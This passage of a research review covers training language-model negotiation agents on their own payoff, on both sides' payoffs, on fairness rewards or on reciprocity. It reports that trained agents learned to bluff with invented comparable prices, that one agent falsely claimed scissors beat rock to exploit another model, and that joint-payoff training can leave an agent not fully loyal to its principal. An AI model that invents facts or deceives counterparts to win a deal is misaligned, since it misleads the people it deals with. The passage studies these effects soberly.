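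Hua and colleagues report results only for the trained agent, not for the other side or the joint surplus. In Marketplace, the two sides' shares of a deal add up to one, so the trained buyer's average of 0.838 leaves at most 0.162 for the seller. Sellers must have ended up worse off unless the untrained buyer closed fewer than about a third of its negotiations. Since the untrained buyer could already complete purchases, most of the buyer's gain from training was probably a transfer from sellers.

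The job-interview results are harder to interpret. The share of agreements that gave the worker its preferred workplace rose from 39% to around 70%. This would be logrolling if the recruiter cared little about the workplace and gained on salary in return, but mostly a transfer if the recruiter wanted a different workplace just as much. The Deal-or-No-Deal results are clearer evidence of value creation in one respect, because payoff training cut impasses to 0.5%, from 4.5% in a version trained only by imitation.

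The value assigned to an impasse can determine what an agent learns, as the calendar task shows. The comparison agent, trained on Marketplace, booked a meeting in 92% of cases, got its principal's best available time in 16%, and scored zero in 63%. After calendar training, the agent booked a meeting in only 74% of cases, but got the best time in 38% and scored zero in 35%.

A missed meeting scores zero, and so does a meeting at the principal's worst available time. After subtracting missed meetings from the zero scores, the comparison agent accepted the worst time in about 55% of cases, compared with about 9% for the trained agent. The principal does better on this scale after training. But the principal's worst time is the best time for the person requesting the meeting, who gets nothing if the meeting is missed. The score also overstates how much the principal gained from refusing if a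 meeting at a bad time still had some value to the principal.

Learning to bargain over price can make an agent worse at negotiating several terms. The Marketplace-trained agent scored 0.371 in the job interview, compared with 0.479 for the untrained model. Price skills carried over to the other price task, where its score rose from 0.318 to 0.502.

### Trained agents and prompted models

In Tabacof and Joglekar's study, training changed how sellers opened negotiations. The untrained sellers mostly began with general conversation and proposed terms in their first message in no more than 26% of negotiations. After training at triple the rate, the 12B seller did so in 76.6% of negotiations and the 31B seller in 99.7%, naming more than six terms on average. These first packages would have given the sellers about 0.75 if buyers had accepted them, about 0.13 more than the final deals did.

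A detailed opening was not the only way for a seller to improve. The 4.5B seller made the largest overall gain at that learning rate, though it opened with terms in only 20.7% of negotiations. An ambitious first package might still have pulled the final deal in the seller's favour, as opening prices may do among untrained agents.

The change was larger among Hua and colleagues' Craigslist buyers. Each buyer had a target price, and the untrained model opened below it in 3% of negotiations, compared with 78% for the fully trained model. Imitation alone had raised the figure to 71%, so payoff training added only 7 percentage points. In one negotiation, the listing price was $275 and the buyer's target was $209. The untrained buyer opened at $209 and eventually paid $275. The trained buyer offered $150 and then $165, rejected a price of $250 and settled at $190.

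Training also sharply reduced disclosure. The Craigslist buyer mentioned its target in 52.7% of its messages before training and 1.0% after imitation. In Marketplace, the untrained buyer revealed its budget or reservation price in 62% of its opening messages, and payoff training almost eliminated this. Keeping a reservation price private helps an agent claim value, and the agent can still share the priorities that logrolling requires.

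The buyers also learned to bluff. After imitation, 29.6% of Craigslist messages referred to market prices or comparable items, up from 3.7%, although the agents had no information about comparable prices. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that the model invented some of these references. A reward that depends only on the final price does not penalize such inventions.

After training on its own payoff, the agent conceded more selectively. In one CaSiNo negotiation, the untrained agent asked for all three packages of food and dropped to one as soon as the other side refused. The trained agent insisted on at least two and gave way on supplies it needed less. Across all CaSiNo games, the agent conceded too much in 17.3% before training, 13.6% after payoff training and 29.4% after imitation alone. Courteous language appeared in 59% of the trained agent's messages, up from 16%, and firm commitments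 in 11%, up from 1%, although the reward measured neither.

When Hua and colleagues used a prompt instead of training, telling the 4B model to infer what the other side wanted, choose an action and predict the response, its average score across four tasks fell from 0.454 to 0.353. Training the model to imitate GPT-5.2 working through the same steps raised the average to 0.546, compared with 0.500 for imitating only GPT-5.2's actions. The untrained model could often work out what the other side wanted, but it predicted the next move correctly only about 54% of the time. Training raised that accuracy by roughly 30 percentage points.

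This test does not rule out simpler prompts, such as an instruction to open below the target and keep it secret. Bergemann and colleagues' study gives some evidence on these, because its prompt already recommended aggressive opening offers and gradual concessions to every model, trained or not. Under the same instructions, the 8B buyer took 22.4% of the surplus per deal from GPT-4.1 before training and 40.8% after imitation. For small models at least, advice on how to bargain was less effective than training to follow it. Larger models may need less training, since the PieArena scaffold improved the deals of several of them without changing their weights.

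## What training on both sides' payoffs, or against tougher partners, changes

A developer who wants an agent to enlarge the joint surplus can add the other side's payoff to the reward, or keep an own-payoff reward and change the partner the agent practises against. Tabacof and Joglekar did neither. In other experiments, both changes have produced agents that reach more deals and a larger joint surplus. But agents trained to value the other side's payoff tend to get the smaller share when they bargain with agents that value only their own.

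### Adding the other side's payoff to the reward

The simplest version gives the other side's payoff a weight, w:

reward = own payoff + w × other side's payoff = (1 − w) × own payoff + w × joint payoff

At w = 0 this is the own-payoff reward. At w = 1 only the total matters, so the price doesn't affect the reward. In the four-deal example, a seller's agent trained at w = 1 would score 60 for deal B, for deal D, and for the same package at $70, even though that price leaves the seller with nothing. This reward encourages the agent to find the best package but not to get a good price for it. At w = 0.5 the agent still prefers a higher price, but it would give up $10 to provide anything worth more than $20 to the buyer.

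In *Emergent Communication through Negotiation*, Cao, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) compared self-interested agents, trained only on their own payoff (w = 0), with agents they call prosocial, trained on the sum of both payoffs (w = 1). The agents were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of language and had to divide peppers, cherries and strawberries. Depending on the condition, they could send binding proposals, strings of arbitrary symbols, both or neither. When they could send only symbols, prosocial pairs reached 99% of the largest possible joint payoff, compared with 75% for self-interested pairs. When they could send both, the figures were 92% and 87%.

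In the prosocial pairs, one agent used the symbols to signal what the items were worth to it, and the other worked out the division. A separate classifier could recover the first agent's values from the messages with 81% accuracy, against 20% by chance. The self-interested agents mostly repeated a single symbol. But prosocial pairs also reached 95% with no communication. Because the reward is shared, one agent can take everything it values without reducing the other's reward, so a high total does not show that both principals did well.

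Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024), in *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, tried the same idea with a language model, GPT-3.5, in Deal-or-No-Deal. In each of ten rounds, two copies played 500 games, and the researchers retrained the model on the dialogues that scored above average. Agreement between copies rose from 6.8% to 96.4% with w = 0 (own payoff only) and to 91.0% with w = 1 (both sides' payoffs). The average joint totals were close, at about 11.6 and 12.1 points out of a possible 15. Most of the improvement came from learning to follow the rules and close a deal, which the model learned equally well from an own-payoff reward.

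The copies trained on the sum ended on the Pareto frontier in 89.6% of games, compared with 46.0% for the others. This advantage did not carry over to games with people, where the figures were 38.0% and 49.0%. The model trained on the sum wrote longer and longer messages, and people sometimes did not read them in full. Liao and colleagues also tried w = −1, which rewards an agent for the other side's losses. The model trained this way did not improve against GPT-4, and in preliminary tests it routinely failed to reach agreements with people.

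### A fairness reward and an uncompromising partner

Chawla, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Be Selfish, But Wisely*, varied the reward and the training partner in one experiment. They were responding to a weakness in Lewis and colleagues' training method, in which the agent practises with a model that imitates human dialogues. About 80% of those dialogues end in agreement, so the model agrees to almost anything. In one game it accepted a deal worth 0 points to itself and 8 to the agent in training. An agent that practises with such a partner never learns that people can walk away from a deal.

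For the reward, they borrowed a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999 to describe people who dislike unequal outcomes:

reward = own points − a × max(0, other's points − own points) − b × max(0, own points − other's points)

The coefficient a penalises being behind and b penalises being ahead. The "selfish" agents had a = b = 0, and the "fair" agents had a = b = 0.75. When a fair agent is ahead, its reward simplifies to 0.25 × own points + 0.75 × other's points, so an extra point for the other side raises its reward more than an extra point for itself. When it is behind, the other side's points reduce its reward. A 5–5 split gives it a reward of 5, while a deal worth 6 to it and 10 to the other side gives it only 3, even though both sides get more points. The formula rewards equality rather than a large joint surplus.

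The researchers trained one selfish and one fair agent against the imitator. They then trained four more agents with these two as frozen partners, which gave six agents in a two-by-three design. A conversation that reached 20 messages counted as an impasse, and both sides scored 0. About 100 people then negotiated with each agent, one game per person.

| Reward | Training partner | Agent's points | Human's points | Joint points | Agent's share | Impasses |
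|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | imitator | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 | 51% | 5.2% |
| Fair | fair | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 | 51% | 6.0% |
| Fair | selfish | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 | 51% | 5.2% |
| Selfish | imitator | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 | 54% | 19.8% |
| Selfish | fair | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 | 53% | 24.4% |
| Selfish | selfish | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 | 49% | 9.7% |

These averages count impasses as zero. The selfish agent trained against another selfish agent had the highest joint total, and Chawla and colleagues conclude that it outperformed the rest by learning to create value for both sides. They compare this to Adam Smith's invisible hand.

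The table supports only part of that conclusion. The six agents' own points did not differ significantly, and two of the fair agents scored slightly more than the agent said to perform best. That agent led the best fair agent by 0.18 joint points, well under the standard error of the difference (about 0.64). Its human partners also scored more than it did. Compared with the selfish agent trained on the imitator, it raised the joint total by 1.81 points, but its human partners received about 1.5 of those points, and its own share was 49% rather than 54%.

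Fewer impasses explain most of the increase. If the agent trained on the imitator had kept its average of 12.82 joint points per deal but matched the other agent's deal rate, its joint total would have risen by about 1.3 points. Better deals account for the remaining 0.5, though the difference in points per deal could be due to chance.

The tougher partner made a difference only under the selfish reward. Fair agents had few impasses whatever they practised against, while a selfish agent that practised against a fair partner had the most. A fair partner is easy to exploit, so a selfish agent learns the same behaviour from it as from the imitator. In 388 conversations between the agents, the two selfish agents trained against easy partners exploited the fair ones but scored extremely low against agents of their own type.

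These were small networks that predate modern assistants, and the comparison used one trained model per condition. Chawla and colleagues also tried to train an agent against a mixture of partners, but training became unstable.

### The game of choosing a disposition

The results so far concern a developer who picks one agent to negotiate with people. If both principals use agents, the value of a disposition to one principal depends on which disposition the other chooses. *Prosocial or Selfish?* (Sunder, Vig and colleagues, 2018) provides scores that can be used to work out each principal's choice.

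Their agents negotiated which of six clauses to include in a contract. Each clause was worth a positive or negative number of points to each side, and the positive values added up to 12 and the negative ones to −12. The agents took turns proposing a full list of clauses, up to 30 offers in all. Each agent used a neural network to choose how many clauses to change in the other side's last offer, then a fixed rule to make the changes that helped its own side most.

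A selfish agent's reward was its own points. A prosocial agent received its own points only if the deal was on the Pareto frontier and gave both sides a positive score, and −0.5 otherwise. Both types received −0.5 after an impasse. The prosocial reward therefore depended on the other side's score but did not include it.

Sunder and colleagues trained agents in pairs, then tested them with their training partners and with agents they had never met. Among pairs that had never met, the only prosocial pair agreed in 97.96% of negotiations and the only selfish pair in 59.00%. Selfish agents outscored prosocial ones in every mixed pair. The table shows the average score for each disposition, where 1 is the most an agent could earn.

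| Own agent | Other side's agent | Own score, strangers | Own score, trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | Prosocial | 0.595 | 0.655 |
| Selfish | Prosocial | 0.720 | 0.730 |
| Prosocial | Selfish | 0.463 | 0.550 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 0.450 | 0.615 |

When the agents have trained together, a principal earns more by choosing a selfish agent, whatever the other principal chooses. It earns 0.730 rather than 0.655 if the other agent is prosocial, and 0.615 rather than 0.550 if the other agent is selfish. The choice is therefore a prisoner's dilemma. The only equilibrium is for both principals to choose selfish agents, although each would earn slightly more if both chose prosocial ones.

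Between strangers, a selfish agent is still the best reply to a prosocial one. Against a selfish agent, a prosocial agent does slightly better than another selfish one would, earning 0.463 instead of 0.450. This makes the choice of agent a game of chicken. In two of its equilibria, one principal picks a selfish agent and the other picks a prosocial one, and each principal would rather be the one with the selfish agent. In a third, each picks a selfish agent about 90% of the time and averages 0.48, well below the 0.595 that two prosocial agents would earn.

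The near-tie depends on which selfish agent is the opponent and may also depend on how impasses are counted. Against one selfish agent, a prosocial agent that had trained against a selfish partner scored 0.50, while another selfish agent scored 0.42. Against the other selfish agent, the prosocial agent did slightly worse than a selfish one, by 0.45 to 0.48. Sunder and colleagues do not state how they include impasses in the averages. If they leave them out, counting impasses as zero would cut the score between selfish agents that had not trained together to about 0.27, and giving way would clearly be the better response to a selfish agent.

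Prosocial strangers agreed often, but only 64% of their deals were both on the frontier and positive for both sides, compared with 95% of the deals between selfish strangers. In an example with two prosocial agents, the final contract included a clause that left each side a point worse off. The prosocial strangers' scores add up to 1.19, almost the same as in the mixed pairings, so replacing one prosocial agent with a selfish one moved value from one side to the other and barely changed the total. The total was much lower when both agents were selfish.

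Sunder and colleagues then had 38 coworkers play three games against each agent. The two selfish agents scored 0.58 and 0.61, and the two prosocial ones scored 0.58 and 0.57. Their human opponents averaged about 0.42 against the selfish agents and 0.60 against the prosocial ones. The selfish agents won far more games, mostly by lowering the other side's score. The human players earned a bonus for beating the agent, which may have made them more combative than people who bargain for money.

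A fifth agent chose among the four others at each turn, and its reward was the sum of both sides' scores. It learned to open with selfish offers and finish with prosocial ones. It scored 0.54 and 0.55 against the two selfish agents, more than any fixed-type agent unfamiliar with them did, but it had practised against all four.

### Knowing who the partner is

A principal might hope that its cooperative agent could recognise selfish partners and refuse to be exploited. Cao and colleagues tested whether an agent could identify its partners by training one fixed agent with a community of ten, either one or five of which were prosocial. In some runs, the fixed agent received a name tag for each partner.

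The tags helped self-interested agents exploit prosocial ones. For example, when a self-interested agent moved first, could send only proposals and faced a community with one prosocial member, tags raised its earnings from 81% to 96% of the most it could earn from that member. With five prosocial members, the figure rose from 82% to 100%. When the fixed agent was prosocial, tags changed the joint payoff by between −2 and +4 percentage points.

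This test could not show whether identification protects a cooperative agent, because the prosocial agent had no reason to protect itself. It was rewarded with the sum of both payoffs, so its reward did not fall when value moved to the other side. To benefit from recognising an exploiter, an agent also needs a reward that falls when it is exploited, and some way to respond.

### Language models trained to reciprocate

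Little work from 2025 or 2026 appears to train language models on both sides' bargaining payoffs, though some studies come close. *Learning to Negotiate* (Anantaprayoon, Babina et al., 2026) gave two copies of a 14B Qwen3 model opposing personas in moral dilemmas. The trained copy's reward was another model's rating of the solution they agreed on, or zero if they failed to agree. The paper reports much better conflict resolution, but neither side had a payoff to divide. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) works with a utility function that includes inequality aversion, but uses supervised examples instead of a bargaining reward.

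*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence. In its main game, Trust-and-Split, two players divide ten coins over several rounds. Each player privately holds rock, paper or scissors, and in each round a coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. The players therefore have to exchange messages to learn who values the coins more. Both then claim a number of coins at the same time. If the claims add up to more than ten, the players receive coins in proportion to their claims.

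If the player who values the coins more always gets them all, each player averages 50 points per round. If both always claim everything, each gets five coins and averages 27.5 points. The researchers trained a 7B Qwen2.5 model on its own payoff, on the sum of both payoffs, and with a method called Advantage Alignment. The table shows each agent's average points per round.

| Own agent's training | Against summed payoffs | Against own payoff | Against Advantage Alignment |
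|---|---|---|---|
| Summed payoffs | 49.9 | 17.5 | 37.1 |
| Own payoff | 50.6 | 27.5 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment | 44.9 | 26.2 | 41.6 |

Agents trained on the sum of both payoffs did almost perfectly with each other but badly against an agent trained only on its own payoff. The selfish agent earned only 0.7 more than a cooperative agent would have, while its partner earned 32.4 less. The joint payoff fell by nearly a third because the selfish agent took coins that were worth ten times as much to its partner. In Sunder and colleagues' contracts, by contrast, a selfish agent mainly shifted value from its partner to itself.

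Advantage Alignment makes an agent's treatment of the other side depend on how the agent itself has fared. In reinforcement learning, the advantage of a move is how much better it turned out than expected. Ordinary training reinforces a move in proportion to the agent's own advantage. Advantage Alignment uses

own advantage + β × γ × other side's advantage × discounted sum of own earlier advantages

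where β sets the strength of the added term and γ discounts over time. If recent rounds have gone well for the agent, the last factor is positive, and training reinforces moves that help the other side. If they have gone badly, it is negative, and training discourages such moves. The agent learns to cooperate with partners that cooperate and to stop when they don't.

If each principal could choose among the three kinds of training, two outcomes in the table would be stable. Both principals could train their agents on their own payoffs and get 27.5 each, or both could train them to reciprocate and get 41.6 each. Training on the sum of the payoffs is never the best reply to the other side's choice, so only reciprocity gives principals a cooperative outcome that neither can gain by abandoning.

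The method also depends on repeated rounds, since an agent in a single sale has no later round in which to retaliate. It was unreliable in training, where two of eight runs ended in greedy play. When Piche and colleagues tried another model, Olmo3 7B, all three runs broke down.

### What a tougher partner teaches

Piche and colleagues also trained new own-payoff agents against frozen partners. One learned to exploit GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model set to low reasoning effort. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model believed it and asked for fewer coins. Against a reciprocating agent, exploitation did not improve the new agent's payoff, and it learned to cooperate. The reward was the same in both cases, so the partner determined what the agent learned, as it did for Chawla and colleagues' selfish agents.

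A tough partner does not always have this effect. In Piche and colleagues' games, every model family became greedy when two copies trained against each other, each on its own payoff. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) likewise reports that training both sides together this way destroyed joint welfare. It also found that own-payoff training made agents more deceptive. Their language was bland, but they made offers beyond the other side's walk-away point.

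The rules may explain part of the difference. In Chawla and colleagues' task, two stubborn agents got nothing, so the learner learned to concede to a stubborn partner. In Trust-and-Split, two players who claim everything still receive half the coins each, so greed never prevents a deal. The difference may also depend on whether the partner is frozen, as in Chawla and colleagues' experiment, or learns at the same time. No experiment here separates these two explanations.

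Agents can also be trained against a variety of partners. Bergemann and colleagues warn that an agent trained against one fixed opponent may learn tricks that work only on that opponent, and they propose using a population of models or earlier copies of the agent. Piche and colleagues used earlier copies. In a game of dividing items, their reciprocating agents averaged 111 points when they also practised against older copies, and 83 points, about what greedy play earns, when they met only the current copy. Older copies did not help without the reciprocal term. Training against a single partner does not always produce a fragile agent, however. Liu and colleagues report that their buyer, trained on its own payoff, kept its advantage against sellers with hostile personas.

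### Whether such an agent still serves its principal

With human partners, agents that showed concern for the other side scored about as well for their principals as selfish agents did. Chawla and colleagues' fair agents averaged about 5.9 points and the selfish ones about 5.6, and Sunder and colleagues' two types scored nearly the same. The fair agents got a smaller share of each deal but made up for it by reaching more deals. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents' deals and liked the agents better. This could matter to a principal who wants repeat business, although neither experiment included a second negotiation with lasting consequences.

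The case against training an agent on both sides' payoffs is strongest when the other side's agent is trained on its own payoff. In Trust-and-Split, an agent trained on summed payoffs received 26% of the joint payoff against such an opponent, and earned 10 points less than a selfish agent would have. The other side may also be able to learn an agent's disposition from its name or behaviour and choose its own agent accordingly. In the game of chicken, if a principal is known to use a prosocial agent, the other side has a reason to choose a selfish one.

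Training on both sides' payoffs creates a loyalty problem even when nobody exploits the agent. An agent trained at w = 1 values a dollar for the other side as much as a dollar for its own, and most people who hire a negotiator would not accept that if they knew. Instructions to get the best price may only partly override the training. Chawla and colleagues recommend being open about a deployed system's main design objectives, which would at least let people refuse to use such an agent.

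An own-payoff reward avoids this conflict, because the agent values the other side's payoff only as a means to a deal. Such an agent can still leave the other side well off, as Chawla and colleagues' selfish agent did when trained with a selfish partner. Dual concern theory suggests giving the other side's payoff a weight between 0 and 1, so that the agent looks for packages good for both sides but still cares about price. The experiments with explicit weights used only −1, 0 and 1, so they do not show which weight would serve a principal best.

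Any reward of this kind also needs the other side's payoffs during training, as *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) points out for social rewards in general. A simulation supplies these payoffs, but real deals between separate companies rarely reveal them. Once trained, the agent can negotiate without seeing them. A marketplace that provides agents to both sides could train them on the joint surplus and keep selfish agents out, but it would need a separate rule for setting the price, because a reward based only on the total does not favour any division of it.
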